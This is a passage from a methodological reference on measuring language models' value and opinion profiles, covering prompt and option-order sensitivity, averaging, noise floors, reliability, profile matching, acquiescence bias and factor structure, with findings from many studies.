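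Models that were sensitive to the prompt were mostly also sensitive to the options. Across models, the correlation between the two mismatch rates was 0.90 for token logits, 0.65 for perplexity and 0.93 for generated text. With Jensen-Shannon distance, the correlations were 0.53 (not statistically significant), 0.89 and 0.89. Model size probably explains some of the correlation. These results mean that a model with strong selection bias is also likely to need several prompts, and that rotating the options under one prompt leaves much of the problem in place.

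### Small changes in wording and layout

The three prompts differed in structure, but changing a single word can also reverse a model's answer. In *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) asked for models' opinions in ten slightly different ways, using the Political Compass Test, a popular online questionnaire of 62 propositions that places people on an economic and a social axis. GPT-3.5 agreed that "sex outside marriage is usually immoral" when the prompt asked for its "thoughts" and disagreed when it asked for its "view". It contradicted itself like this on 23 of the 62 propositions, and Mistral 7B did so on 14.

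The overall scores also changed with the wording. For each model, the largest gap between its scores under two wordings was bigger than the gap between the positions the test's website gave Joe Biden and Donald Trump in 2020. Both models still stayed in the left-libertarian quarter of the chart under every wording, so that result was stable but did not distinguish them.

In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) found large effects in stronger models. They gave GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Llama 3.1 405B and Mistral Large 180 questions from international opinion surveys. They reversed the response scale and varied whether the model had to reply with a number or the text of the option. On a scale from 0 to 1, the resulting shifts were often larger than 0.114, the standard deviation between countries in the human data.

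This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to say which country a model resembles. Its effect on comparisons between models is less clear, because a shift that affects all of them equally would leave their differences intact. Didenko and colleagues offer some encouraging evidence. They gave twenty models scenarios with two defensible courses of action and varied the role the model played, the topic, the language and the temperature. Absolute scores moved by more than 20% of the scale, but the models kept much the same rank order. Reversing the options, however, can change the rank order because models such as LLaMA-30B and GPT-3.5 Turbo prefer different option letters.

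### How much newer models have improved

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, measured how the correct answer's position affects the accuracy of more recent models on MMLU, the exam described earlier. They put the correct answer at A for every question, then at B, C and D, and recorded the gap between the best and worst positions. When the models answered directly, the gap was 15.3 percentage points for the small Qwen3-1.7B, 8.1 for DeepSeek-V4 and 3.6 for GPT-5.2. Asking DeepSeek-V4 to think step by step reduced its gap to 1.5 points. They describe models trained to reason at length before answering as nearly immune to position bias.

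The improvement was uneven. Adding five worked examples to the prompt raised the gap for Qwen3-1.7B to 56.9 points. GPT-5.2 had a gap of 20.8 points in Chinese even when it reasoned first.

A model that is barely affected by option order on an exam may still be swayed by it on value questions. If a label doubles an option's odds, a model that is 99% sure of its answer will end up between 98% and 99.5%, depending on the order, while a model that is evenly split will swing between 33% and 67%. A strong model is nearly certain of its answers to most exam questions it finds easy, but about evenly split on well-written dilemmas. However, Tjuatja and colleagues did not find that uncertain answers were easier to sway in the models they tested, so this concern is plausible but unconfirmed.

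Direct evidence on opinions is mixed. In *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026), flipping the response scale moved average answers by about 0.20 on a scale from 0 to 1, always towards the later options, though the model was the small Phi-3-mini. In *Stance Drift* (2026), reversing the answer choices changed a summary score only from 0.570 to 0.584. Many individual answers can change and cancel out without moving a summary score, so this result mainly supports relying on the summary.

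Letting a model reason may also change the preference itself. Khan and colleagues had models rate job applicants' cover letters that GPT-4o had rewritten in contrasting cultural tones, such as individualist and collectivist. When the models had to explain themselves before rating, their preferences shifted significantly on three of the six cultural dimensions. The largest shift, for long-term against short-term orientation, was 0.770 on a scale from −1 to 1. If reasoning reduces position bias and also changes the ratings, a researcher can't assume that the new profile is just the old one with less bias.

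### Does averaging recover a preference or invent a neutral one?

Averaging over option orders is standard practice, but researchers disagree about what the result means. *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika et al., 2025) defends the practice most strongly. Models asked to choose between pairs of outcomes sometimes picked A in both orders, and the paper interprets this as indifference. On this view, a model that has no preference but must name one option falls back on the same letter each time, so the 50–50 split produced by averaging is the right answer.

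Their evidence is that utility models, which assign each outcome a number and predict choices from the numbers, fit much better after averaging. Shen and colleagues' corrected profiles give some independent support. For both 70B-class models they tested, the correction slightly raised the correlation between the profile and the model's ratings of concrete actions. If averaging only replaced answers with noise or neutrality, the correlation should have fallen.

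But the better fit is weaker evidence than it seems. Before averaging, the data contain both "X over Y" and "Y over X", and no set of utilities can predict both. Averaging removes the contradiction whether the model was indifferent, inattentive or unable to understand the question. A model that always picked option A would fit perfectly after averaging, with the same utility for everything.

Economists ran into the same difficulty with people. *Convergence to Utility Maximization and the Indifference Hypothesis* (2024) quotes Davidson and Marschak's old warning that treating every inconsistent choice as indifference would probably "make indifference all-pervasive". The paper still allows for indifference but limits which choices can count as indifference.

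Something similar would work for language models. A researcher could include pairs for which indifference would be absurd, such as saving one life or a thousand. If a model picks A in both orders even on these pairs, doing the same on other pairs is poor evidence of indifference. Publishing the results for each order would also help, because averages can't distinguish a model that picks at random from one that always picks A. With four options, the first model picks each option about 25% of the time in every order, while the second always picks whichever option is labeled A. Averaged across the orders, both models pick each option about 25% of the time.

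Averaging therefore seems right for keeping letter preferences out of comparisons between models. If it produces a flat profile, however, the average alone is not enough evidence that the model's attitude is neutral.

### Forced choice

The same disagreement comes up when researchers make a model pick a side. The Political Compass Test has no neutral option, and 10 of the 12 earlier studies that Röttger and colleagues reviewed used prompts that pushed the model to choose. Without such a prompt, three of the four GPT models they tested gave no valid answers, and the most compliant model, a version of Mistral 7B, gave them only 75.8% of the time. In a sample of 100 invalid replies, 63% presented arguments for both sides and only 6% refused outright. Röttger and colleagues argue that an answer the model had to be pushed into giving is not a sound basis for conclusions about the model.

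*Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the practical case for forcing models to choose from a fixed set of answers. Doing so loses nuance but makes large comparisons possible, and earlier work by Rozado found that models lean in the same political direction on many different tests. Forcing a choice may also help tell models apart, because if every model answers "no preference" whenever it can, their profiles will all be the same.

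Including a neutral option can hide the preferences a model shows without one. Khan and colleagues re-examined the finding in *Utility Engineering* that GPT-4o values lives in some countries above lives in others. On a five-point scale with "no preference" in the middle, GPT-4o chose the middle for every pair of countries, so all 11 countries scored exactly 0.50. On a four-point scale without a middle, a ranking of countries appeared. Khan and colleagues conclude that such answers are largely products of the question format.

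That may go a little too far. They compared each pair in both orders, so a habit of picking one position would have cancelled out, but some lean towards particular countries remained. One would also expect a developer to train a model to answer "no preference" to such a question. The forced ranking could reflect a weak but real tendency, or it could be an accident of how the model breaks ties. Deciding between these would require checking whether the ranking predicts anything the model does when nobody asks it to compare countries.

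Models' answers can also change when the options are removed altogether. When Röttger and colleagues asked models to write short opinion pieces with a clear stance, the majority answer changed on 19 of the 62 propositions for GPT-3.5 and on 23 for Mistral 7B. Every change was from agreement in multiple choice to disagreement in free text, which suggests that at least one of the formats biases models towards agreeing or disagreeing, whatever the proposition.

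The same forcing prompt can also produce a full profile for one model and an almost empty one for another. GPT-3.5 gave valid answers at least 80.6% of the time under every forcing prompt, while GPT-4 gave few or none. Llama 2 models complied with a firm instruction but stopped answering when the prompt added that the user would otherwise lose their job.

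## How to measure whether profiles separate models

Any two profiles differ a little, even when they come from the same model. To tell whether a gap reflects different priorities, a researcher needs a suitable measure of distance between profiles and an estimate of how large that distance gets when only the prompt or the random sampling changes.

### Distance and centring

Suppose two models rate four values on a six-point scale, and their profiles are (5, 5, 4, 5) and (5, 4, 5, 5). A popular way to compare lists of numbers is cosine similarity:

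cos(x, y) = Σ xᵢyᵢ / √(Σ xᵢ² × Σ yᵢ²)

The cosine similarity between two lists of ratings equals 1 when one list is a multiple of the other. Here it is 90/91, or about 0.99, so the models look almost identical, although they disagree about which value matters least. The cosine is high because all the ratings are close to 5.

Centring each profile by subtracting its average rating solves this problem. Both models average 4.75, so their centred profiles are (0.25, 0.25, −0.75, 0.25) and (0.25, −0.75, 0.25, 0.25), which have a cosine of −0.33. This is also the Pearson correlation of the original ratings, because the correlation formula includes centring.

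Correlation ignores the size of the gaps between ratings. The profile (5, 5, 1, 5) correlates perfectly with (5, 5, 4, 5), even though its lowest rating is four points below the others instead of one. If size matters, a researcher can centre both profiles and take the mean absolute difference, which is 1.1 points here.

Subtracting each model's own average doesn't remove the priorities that all the models share. Suppose ten models' average ratings are 5.5 for benevolence, 4.5 for self-direction, 3 for tradition and 2 for power. Model A's ratings are 5.75, 4.25, 2.75 and 2.25, and model B's are 5.25, 4.75, 3.25 and 1.75. The two profiles correlate at 0.93, mostly because both models rate benevolence far above power, as the other models do. Subtracting the ten-model average for each value leaves (0.25, −0.25, −0.25, 0.25) for A and the opposite for B, so the correlation becomes −1.

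This second centring makes the models' remaining scores on each value add up to zero, so if one model is above average, others must be below average. With M models that vary equally, the correlations between different models average about −1/(M − 1), or −0.14 for eight models. A researcher should therefore compare correlations between profiles of the same model with those between different models, instead of comparing either with zero.

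If a profile consists of answer distributions, a common choice is the Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD). It compares two distributions p and q with their average m:

JSD = ½ Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ / mᵢ) + ½ Σ qᵢ ln(qᵢ / mᵢ)

With natural logarithms, JSD is measured in nats and has a maximum of ln 2, or about 0.69. Shared answers are less of a problem here, because a question that all models answer identically adds zero to every distance. But JSD does not depend on the order of the options. If one model always answers "very important", the JSD is 0.69 whether the other always answers "rather important" or "not at all important". The Earth Mover's Distance (EMD) counts how many steps along the scale one model's answers must move to match the other's, so on a four-point scale it is 1 for the first pair and 3 for the second.

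### The noise floor

Ask a model the same question ten times, then ten times more, and the two sets of answers will rarely match exactly. With k options and n replies in each set, the expected JSD between them is about

(k − 1) / (4n) nats

The formula follows from two facts. When distributions are close, JSD is roughly one eighth of the sum of (difference in share)² / pᵢ. The squared difference between two sampled shares averages 2pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)/n. With four options and ten replies, the floor is 0.075 nats. The formula is a large-sample approximation that gets worse when some options are rare. A model that always gives the same answer has a floor of zero.

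A floor of 0.075 can hide a real difference. If one model splits its answers 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%, and another splits them 30%, 40%, 20% and 10%, the true JSD is only 0.007. With ten replies from each model, a researcher would measure about 0.08, and nine tenths of that would be noise. It takes about 100 replies per model for the floor to fall to the size of the true difference. Using more questions also helps, because the floor is much more predictable for an average over 200 questions than for a single question, so a researcher can subtract it.

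The floor should include changes of format as well as new random draws, because a new wording or option order can move a profile further than a new draw does. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) calls an apparent value difference uninterpretable if an equivalent format would reverse it.

Nguyen and Ahmad show how large the format part can be. They placed models on the Inglehart-Welzel map, which turns ten survey questions into two coordinates, one for survival against self-expression and one for traditional against secular-rational values. Changing only the tone of the instructions moved Mistral 7B by up to 2.41 units, slightly more than the 2.39 units between GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.6 under neutral instructions. Qwen2.5-3B moved by at most 0.11 units, so a floor measured on one model can be badly wrong for another.

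An average noise floor can hide the same problem. On the homosexuality question, the median model's noise was only 0.57 times the spread between models, which looks acceptable, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 kept changing its answer to that question. The worst combination of model and question had noise 5.56 times the spread.

The floor also depends on the probe. *Knowing But Not Doing* (2026) reports that, across five wordings of each task, scores on the 40-item PVQ varied by 9.3% of their average and decisions in concrete scenarios by only 2.5%. The scenarios don't necessarily separate models better, since models may also differ less on them.

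For yes-or-no verdicts, how often a model agrees with itself serves as the noise floor. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) had four models judge 2,939 moral scenarios, and pairs of models agreed on 63.4% to 77.3% of them, 70.8% on average. If a model repeated only 75% of its own verdicts on a second run, 71% agreement with another model would be hardly any evidence of a difference. For this reason, the study measured each model's consistency before interpreting any changes.

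### Splitting up the variance

If a researcher has put the same questions to several models in several formats, one analysis can estimate all the sources of variation together. Generalizability theory, a branch of psychometrics, treats each score as a sum:

score = overall average + model + value + format + (model × value) + (model × format) + (value × format) + residual

The model term is positive for a model that rates everything highly. The value term captures the priorities all models share, such as benevolence over power. The model × value term measures how models differ in their priorities. For example, it is positive for a model's security score if that score is higher than one would predict from the model's usual ratings and the other models' ratings of security. The residual contains random sampling variation and any change in a model's priorities from one format to the next.

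Centring removes most of these terms. If a researcher subtracts each model's average and each value's average separately within every format, only the model × value term and the residual are left. The reliability of the model × value part, after averaging over F formats, is then

reliability = σ²(model × value) / (σ²(model × value) + σ²(noise) / F)

where σ² is a variance and the noise is the residual. Suppose the model × value variance is 0.04 and the noise variance is 0.12. With one format the reliability is 0.04 / 0.16 = 0.25. With nine formats the noise shrinks to 0.013, and the reliability rises to 0.75. Reaching 0.9 would take 27 formats.

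If the reliability with one format is 0.25, centred profiles from two different formats should correlate at about 0.25, and averages over two separate sets of nine formats should correlate at about 0.75.

Repeating one format many times would raise the reliability less. If format contributes 0.10 to the noise variance and sampling contributes 0.02, a hundred repetitions of one format almost eliminate the 0.02 but leave the 0.10, so the reliability rises only from 0.25 to 0.29. This is consistent with the analysis that Didenko and colleagues cite, in which 20 repetitions barely raised the reliability.

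Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, gives an extreme example. The probe reads a model's internal activations for signs that the model recognises an evaluation, so it is not a value probe, but the statistics are the same. Noël combined six prompts that announce an evaluation with six that suggest ordinary use, and tested four models of different sizes. Differences between the models made up 0.8% of the variance in the scores. With one pair of prompts, the reliability was 0.018. Unlimited test items would have raised it only to 0.021, while unlimited prompts would have raised it to 0.541. The correlation between a model's score and its size ranged from −0.99 to +0.94, depending on the prompts.

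Noël also found that reliability is easy to overstate. The 36 combinations came from only 12 prompts, so they were not independent. Treating them as independent gave a reliability of 0.629 for the full design, while the correct analysis gave 0.257. A value study that combines three wordings with four option orders would make the same mistake if it counted them as twelve independent formats.

Averaging over prompt formats can produce reliable estimates when there is a signal to measure. *Measured or Real?* (2026) estimated how difficult each exam question is for a given model. Estimates from a single prompt configuration had a reliability of at most 0.65 for every model, but averages over 32 configurations reached at least 0.85 for every model that scored above chance. Averaging can't create a signal where none exists, so two models served as negative controls.

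Which noise to include depends on the claim. A format that raises every model's security score by half a point doesn't change which model rates security higher, but it does affect a statement such as "this model rates security at 4.2". Psychometricians therefore use a relative coefficient for comparisons and an absolute coefficient, which also counts shared format effects as noise, for levels. *Language-model ratings of depression reflect the rater more than the patient* (2026) calculates both for a study in which models rate patients. Both are also useful for value probes, though a study that only compares models can use the relative coefficient alone.

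One of the two imaginary probes from the beginning of this reference always returns a uniform profile. It has no variance of any kind, so its reliability is 0/0, which is undefined. Researchers should therefore report the model × value variance as well as the ratio. The other probe returns random numbers from 1 to 10, so its true model × value variance and its reliability are zero, however many formats there are. Two models' mean scores on a value over nine formats would still differ by 1.1 points on average, and a researcher without the noise estimate might mistake that for a real difference. In a small study, the estimated model × value variance can be negative, in which case researchers normally report it as zero.

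### Matching profiles to models

A more direct test is to set aside some profiles and try to work out which model produced each one. If the probe carries no information about the models, the matches will be no more accurate than chance.

In *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling*, Shao, Tao and colleagues (2026) tested whether classifiers could identify nine models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-V3.2, from their questionnaire answers. Each model answered seven questionnaires (157 items in total) on personality, moral foundations and social attitudes, five times in Chinese and five times in English. Classifiers trained on four runs identified the models in the fifth with 81% to 83% accuracy, compared with 11% by chance. Classifiers trained on English answers identified models from their Chinese answers with 78% accuracy,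 and those trained on Chinese answers identified models from their English answers with 73% accuracy.

However, much of this information has nothing to do with what the models value. In another test, Shao and colleagues gave the classifiers only the pattern of missing answers, meaning the items for which a model gave no valid option in five attempts. Accuracy was still 67% to 78%. DeepSeek-V3.2 failed to answer 37.8% of the items and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite only 1.9%, so this pattern alone easily distinguishes them. The main test also used one set of instructions and a fixed item order, so stable habits in filling in a scale could also have helped the classifiers.

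Huang, Lu and Cai (2026), in *Same Judgment, Different Yes*, controlled for more of these habits. They collected 1.1 million replies from eight models, including Claude Opus 5, GPT-6.1 sol and Qwen3.8-27B, in six languages. The models judged up to 105 short moral stories (45 in Korean and French). The full set had 26 stories about acceptable acts, 46 about contested ones and 33 about clear violations. Each model has one profile per language, 48 in all, with one score per story. The models made moral judgments about particular acts rather than rating values, so the results apply to value probes only by analogy.

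In the main version, the model picked a letter that stood for a complete statement, such as "I oppose what Elsa did." Huang and colleagues asked every question in both directions (for example, whether an act was wrong and whether it was right) and listed the statements in both orders. They averaged the results so that a general preference for a letter or for the word in the question would largely cancel out.

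For each profile, they then found the most similar of the other 47. Five of those 47 come from the same model in other languages, so picking at random would match about 5 of the 48 profiles to the same model. To remove the shared structure, they subtracted the average verdict on each story over all models in that language, and then each profile's own average. The table gives the number of profiles whose most similar profile came from the same model.

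| How similarity was calculated | Letter answers | Free sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation of raw profiles | 25 | 12 |
| Mean absolute difference of raw profiles | 30 | 10 |
| Correlation after removing the shared structure | 39 | 15 |

Removing shared structure by centring the profiles made a large difference because all models treat the violations as wrong and the acceptable acts as acceptable. The raw profiles of different models in the same language correlated at 0.81 on average, not much below the 0.88 for one model in two languages. After centring, these averages were −0.12 and 0.56. Centring eight models would produce a value close to −0.12 anyway, so the evidence for a signature is the 0.56 correlation between one model's profiles in two languages.

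Centring also removed a real difference in severity between models. In the four languages with the most stories, the model accounted for 84% of the variance in the profiles' average verdicts, so some models were consistently more severe than others across those languages. A researcher interested in severity should therefore not centre the profiles. The mean absolute difference, which keeps differences in severity, identified five more profiles than the raw correlation did.

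The signature was weakest on clear violations. On acceptable acts, the raw correlation was 0.79 for the same model in different languages and 0.69 for different models in the same language. On contested acts, the figures were 0.70 and 0.62. On violations they were 0.43 and 0.46, so the same-model correlation was no longer higher. The signature partly returned after centring (0.36 against −0.10), which suggests that models do differ on violations, but only slightly compared with what they share.

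The reason free sentences identified only 15 profiles is less clear. Huang and colleagues suggest that sentences express fewer degrees of opinion. With free sentences, 81% of the story scores were at one end of the scale, compared with 49% for letters. A model that has no firm verdict on a story may choose different letters when the question or the order changes, so its average falls somewhere in the middle. If so, some of the inconsistency that researchers usually treat as noise is informative once they average over it in a balanced way. Huang and colleagues don't claim to have established this. They also left out undecided sentences, which made up much of the 15% of free replies without a clear verdict.

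Two more results are reasons not to treat 39 out of 48 as a general rule. First, the signature was strong for GPT-6.1 sol, whose centred profiles in any two languages correlated at 0.69 or more, but for GPT-6 luna the correlation was sometimes about zero. Second, a single wording identifies models less well than the average across wordings does. The median correlation was 0.82 between profiles of the same model made with different pairs of terms, such as wrong and right or oppose and support, and 0.72 between profiles of different models made with the same terms. In a study with one pair of terms, the differences between models would have been only slightly larger than the differences caused by wording.

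The scoring rule can also distort a profile. When Huang and colleagues asked negative questions ("Wasn't what Finn did wrong?") and told the model to begin with yes or no, a fixed reading of that first word contradicted the rest of the sentence in 31.3% of replies, compared with 3.3% for plain questions. The models' judgments stayed much the same, but a profile built from the first word would have shown different ones.

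A classifier's mistakes in matching profiles to models can also be informative. In *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025), models from the same company clustered together once the scores were centred, and the direction in which they differed most reflected how much they valued loyalty. On a probe like this, a classifier might recognise the company and then guess the model. But models from the same company don't always have similar profiles. Shao and colleagues found that Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the most similar profiles of all, while Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite were clearly different. It would help if studies reported how often a classifier finds the right company as well as the right model.

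### Rank-order stability

Psychologists have an older test for whether differences between people last. They rank everyone on a value, rank them again later, and correlate the two rankings. If the differences last, someone who valued tradition more than most people at 20 should still do so at 28, even if everyone has become more traditional.

In *Stick to your Role!*, Kovač, Portelas and colleagues (2024) adapted this to language models by comparing answers across contexts instead of over time. They had each model play 60 characters from Tolkien's books or 50 real people. After a short conversation about a joke, a poem, chess, grammar or history, the model answered the 40-item PVQ in character. For each value, they ranked the characters after each conversation and correlated the rankings. The most stable model, a version of Mixtral 8x7B, scored 0.43 for the fictional characters and 0.50 for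 the real people. For comparison, a study that followed people from age 20 to 28 found 0.66.

Kovač and colleagues also measured ipsative stability, which is how well one character's ranking of the ten values holds up between conversations. When the conversations grew from 3 messages to 43, Mixtral's rank-order stability fell from 0.42 to 0.15, but its ipsative stability hardly changed. The characters had drifted towards the same profile, so they were harder to tell apart even though each one's answers were steady.

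These models are old, so the numbers probably don't describe current ones. But the method also works with models in place of characters. A researcher ranks the models on each value under one format, ranks them again under another and correlates the rankings. Didenko and colleagues found this kind of stability in twenty models, which kept much the same order even though their absolute scores moved a lot. Like a ranked list of values, though, the correlation ignores the distance between scores, so if several models score almost the same, their order will depend on random noise.

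### What each index misses

The next table shows the index values for five imaginary probes. Each probe covers ten models and many formats. After centring the profiles, a researcher matches one new profile per model to one reference profile per model.

| Imaginary probe | Reliability | Correct matches | Rank-order stability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always returns a uniform profile | Undefined | 1 of 10, by guessing | Undefined |
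| Returns random numbers | About 0 | About 1 of 10 | About 0 |
| One model is very unusual and the other nine are the same | Can be close to 1 | About 2 of 10 | About 0.27 on the values where it stands out |
| Differences are tiny but perfectly stable | Close to 1 | 10 of 10 | Close to 1 |
| Models share all priorities but favour different option letters, and the option order never changes | Can be close to 1 | Up to 10 of 10 | Can be close to 1 |

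Reliability is most misleading for the probe with one unusual model. That model supplies all of the model × value variance, so the reliability index can be excellent even though the probe can't distinguish the other nine from each other. Shao and colleagues' data show a milder version of this problem. Their models differed significantly on 19 of 20 dimensions, but the largest contrasts mostly involved Kimi-K2, and the two Claude models had few large differences. Comparing two particular models therefore requires looking at the results for that pair.

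Matching is the least informative about the size of differences, because small differences add up over many questions. Suppose two models' average answers to each question differ by 0.2 standard deviations of the noise, and a researcher knows both models' average profiles. The researcher could identify the model 54% of the time from one answer, compared with 50% by guessing, and 92% of the time from answers to 200 independent questions. No individual question would show a convincing difference, and a user might never notice the difference between the models.

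Researchers can also raise any of these indexes by choosing questions on which the models differ, as is normal in tests of ability. In *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) drop exam questions that models answer correctly more than 95% of the time and those that hardly correlate with the total score. They then select questions to suit each model, and on average need about 41 of HellaSwag's 5,600 questions to estimate a model's ability well. In *Revitalizing Saturated Benchmarks*, Etzine, Hashemi and colleagues (2025) give the most weight to groups of questions with the largest gaps between models. This widened the gap between their baseline and their most powerful model on the ARC-Challenge exam from 17.0% to 46.8%.

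On value questions, the same procedure could select noise. If two identical models answer 200 questions with random variation, the average gap between their answers is 1.1 standard deviations of that variation, but on the 20 questions with the largest gaps it is 2.9. A probe made of those 20 questions would seem to separate the models very well, but in new replies the gap would fall back to 1.1. Researchers using this procedure should choose questions with one set of replies and measure separation with another.

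### Models with known values

A researcher can't use any of these indexes to distinguish a stable difference in values from a stable difference in something else, as the last row of the table shows. Doing so requires a positive control, a case where the right answer is known in advance. The clearest would be a set of models trained to hold different values.

A researcher could train several copies of one model, at least two to favour security and at least two to favour stimulation, using different examples for each copy. The examples should be ordinary advice, because a copy trained on questionnaires might only learn how to fill in the test. If the probe works, the security copies' profiles should be closer to each other than to those of the stimulation copies, and security should stand out in their centred profiles.

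Some copies should get the same amount of training on neutral text. If the probe separates these copies from each other just as well, it is probably picking up traces of the training data rather than values. The researcher could also vary the share of examples that favour security, say 10%, 30% and 100%, to find the smallest difference the probe can detect. Neighbouring values in Schwartz's circle, such as security and conformity, would be a harder test than opposite values.

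If the probe fails to tell the copies apart, the training may not have changed the model's values. Researchers would have to check this separately, for example by asking people to compare the copies' advice without knowing which copy wrote it. If the probe succeeds, that only shows it can detect differences as large as those the training produced, and commercial models may differ by less.

Role-playing, as in Kovač and colleagues' experiment, is an easier substitute. If a probe gives Gandalf and a villain the same profile, either the probe has missed a difference or the model can't play the parts. But a probe can pass this test too easily, because the prompt names the character. The model may predict how Gandalf would fill in a questionnaire, which is little evidence that the probe can detect values the prompt hasn't suggested.

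## Whether probes separate one value from another

A probe can distinguish ten models without measuring each of the ten values separately. If the scores for power, tradition and hedonism always rise and fall together, for example, they amount to a single measurement.

### What ten separate scores require

According to Schwartz's theory, items for the same value should get similar ratings, scores for neighbouring values should correlate positively, and scores for opposed values should correlate negatively. Calculating these correlations requires a group of profiles, which can come from many people, many models or many runs of one model.

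The usual measure of agreement between items is Cronbach's alpha. In its standardised form it is

α = k × r̄ / (1 + (k − 1) × r̄)

where k is the number of items for a value and r̄ is their average correlation. Three items that correlate at 0.4 have an alpha of 0.67, and six such items have an alpha of 0.80, so a longer questionnaire gets a higher alpha even if its items agree no better. A high alpha also doesn't establish that the items measure the intended value. If benevolence items correlate with power items as strongly as with each other, both values can have an excellent alpha while their scores are interchangeable.

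Centring pushes correlations between values below zero, as it does between models. After centring, ten unrelated values with equal variance would correlate at −0.11 on average, so opposed values should correlate well below that.

### Agreeing with every item

A model that rates every PVQ item 6 has a flat profile, whatever it values. Many models have a milder version of this habit. Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, describe a rating as

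x = m + k(θ − m) + b + ε

Here m is the midpoint of the scale, θ is the respondent's trait, b is a lean towards one end of the scale regardless of content, and ε is noise. k is 1 for ordinary items and −1 for reverse-keyed items, where agreement indicates less of the trait, such as "I keep my cool" in a test of neuroticism.

On a five-point scale, a respondent whose anxiety is 4 and who has no bias towards agreeing rates the ordinary items 4 and the reverse-keyed items 2. A respondent with average anxiety of 3, whose bias towards agreeing adds one point to every answer, rates both kinds 4. Without reverse-keyed items, these two people would get the same score.

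Across a group, average ratings of the two kinds of item correlate negatively if respondents differ mainly in the trait, and positively if they differ mainly in their lean. Meyer and colleagues gave a 300-item personality inventory to 56 models and compared the answers with those of 20,993 people. For neuroticism, the correlation ρ was −0.82 in people and +0.68 in models. The lean accounts for (1 + ρ)/2 of the differences between respondents, which is 9% in people and 84% in models. Across all five traits, the lean's share ranged from 9% to 16% in people and from 81% to 90% in models. The ten commercial models leaned less than the 46 open ones, and on two traits they leaned no more than the median person.

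A shared lean makes all items that are not reverse-keyed correlate, which inflates alpha. On tests with few or no reverse-keyed items, the models' alpha reached 0.85 to 0.96. On tests where about half the items were reverse-keyed, the items hardly correlated. Every PVQ item describes someone who values something, so none is reverse-keyed, and a high alpha on raw PVQ ratings is therefore weak evidence of anything.

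Centring removes much of the problem for value profiles, because the lean adds the same amount to every value. The figures of 81% to 90% therefore don't apply to centred profiles. Meyer and colleagues also tested personality and risk-taking, not values.

Centring can't restore differences that are lost when ratings hit the end of the scale. Suppose a model would rate benevolence 5.5, self-direction 4.5, tradition 3 and power 2, and a lean towards high ratings adds two points to each. On a scale that stops at 6, the ratings become 6, 6, 5 and 4. Benevolence and self-direction are now tied, and the gap between benevolence and power has shrunk from 3.5 points to 2.

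### Averaging many items

Profiles can also become flat because researchers average several items for each value. If single ratings have a standard deviation of σ, and n items for one value correlate at r̄, the standard deviation of their average is

σ × √((1 + (n − 1) × r̄) / n)

Averaging n items leaves the spread of scores unchanged if the items agree perfectly, and shrinks it by a factor of √n if they are unrelated. Random ratings from 1 to 6 have a standard deviation of 1.7, which falls to 1.0 with three items per value and 0.4 with twenty. A long questionnaire can therefore score every value near the middle of the scale, which readers may mistake for balanced priorities.

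This shrinkage is useful when it removes noise, but it also hides real disagreement between items. A model that rates three benevolence items 6, 2 and 4 and three power items 3, 5 and 4 scores 4 on both values. The same happens with people. In the human data that Rozen and colleagues use, the centred averages for the three parts of universalism are 0.50 for concern for others, 0.37 for tolerance and −0.10 for nature. A single universalism score would be about 0.26, which describes none of them very well. Publishing the spread of item ratings next to each score would show whether a middling score comes from middling ratings.

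### Factor structure and measurement invariance

Before comparing the scores of two groups, psychologists check for measurement invariance, which means that the items measure the same thing in both. *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* (2025) argues that researchers must run this check before they interpret a model's score on a human test as a human trait. The standard method, confirmatory factor analysis, models the answer to each item as

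answer = intercept + loading × factor + noise

The factor is the trait the items are supposed to share, and the loading is how strongly an item depends on it. Metric invariance requires equal loadings in both groups, and strong invariance also requires equal intercepts. If people and models have different intercepts, a model can score higher than a person with the same level of the trait.

An even more basic requirement is that the expected factors fit the models' answers. *Delving Into the Psychology of Machines* (2025) tested this on five models' answers to a questionnaire about how students regulate their own learning. The comparative fit index (CFI) is 1 for a perfect fit, and researchers usually want at least 0.90 or 0.95. The CFI for the questionnaire's five factors ranged from 0.71 for LLaMa to 0.83 for GPT. The root mean square error of approximation (RMSEA), which should be below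 about 0.06, ranged from 0.07 for GPT to 0.14 for Gemini and Claude. Merging two of the factors left every CFI unchanged to two decimals.

Alpha would not necessarily have revealed the problem. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) reviews an earlier test in which Dorner and colleagues gave three models a personality questionnaire. The factors fitted far too poorly to be acceptable, even where alpha was satisfactory.

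These tests concern learning and personality, so they are only indirect evidence about values. Plisiecki, Siudaj and colleagues (2026) included values in a broader study, *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses*. They gave 45 questionnaires to 50 models and reduced each questionnaire to one score. A single component, a weighted sum of the 45 scores, captured 47.1% of the variation between models. It partly reflected how readily a model claims feelings and bodily experiences, and partly how socially desirable its answers were.

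Something similar could distort a PVQ profile. A model trained not to claim experiences might give low ratings to both having a good time and seeking excitement. Hedonism and stimulation would then correlate, as the theory predicts, but the cause would be that training. Centring wouldn't remove this effect, because the training would affect some values more than others.

### Rozen and colleagues' test of the circle

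Ordinary factor analysis is not ideal for Schwartz's values, which are supposed to form a circle of overlapping neighbours instead of separate factors. *Neural network embeddings recover value dimensions from psychometric survey items* (2025) explains that researchers developed the theory together with multidimensional scaling, which places each value as a point on a flat map. Values with high correlations lie close together, and values with negative correlations lie far apart.

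Rozen and colleagues applied this to GPT-4, Gemini 1.0 Pro, two Llama 3.1 models and two Gemma 2 models. They ran each of five prompts 300 times at temperature 0 and 300 times at 0.7. In each run, the model answered all 57 PVQ-RR items in one session, and the researchers calculated a centred score for each of the 19 values. They then correlated the scores for each pair of values within each set of 300 runs and turned the correlations into a map.

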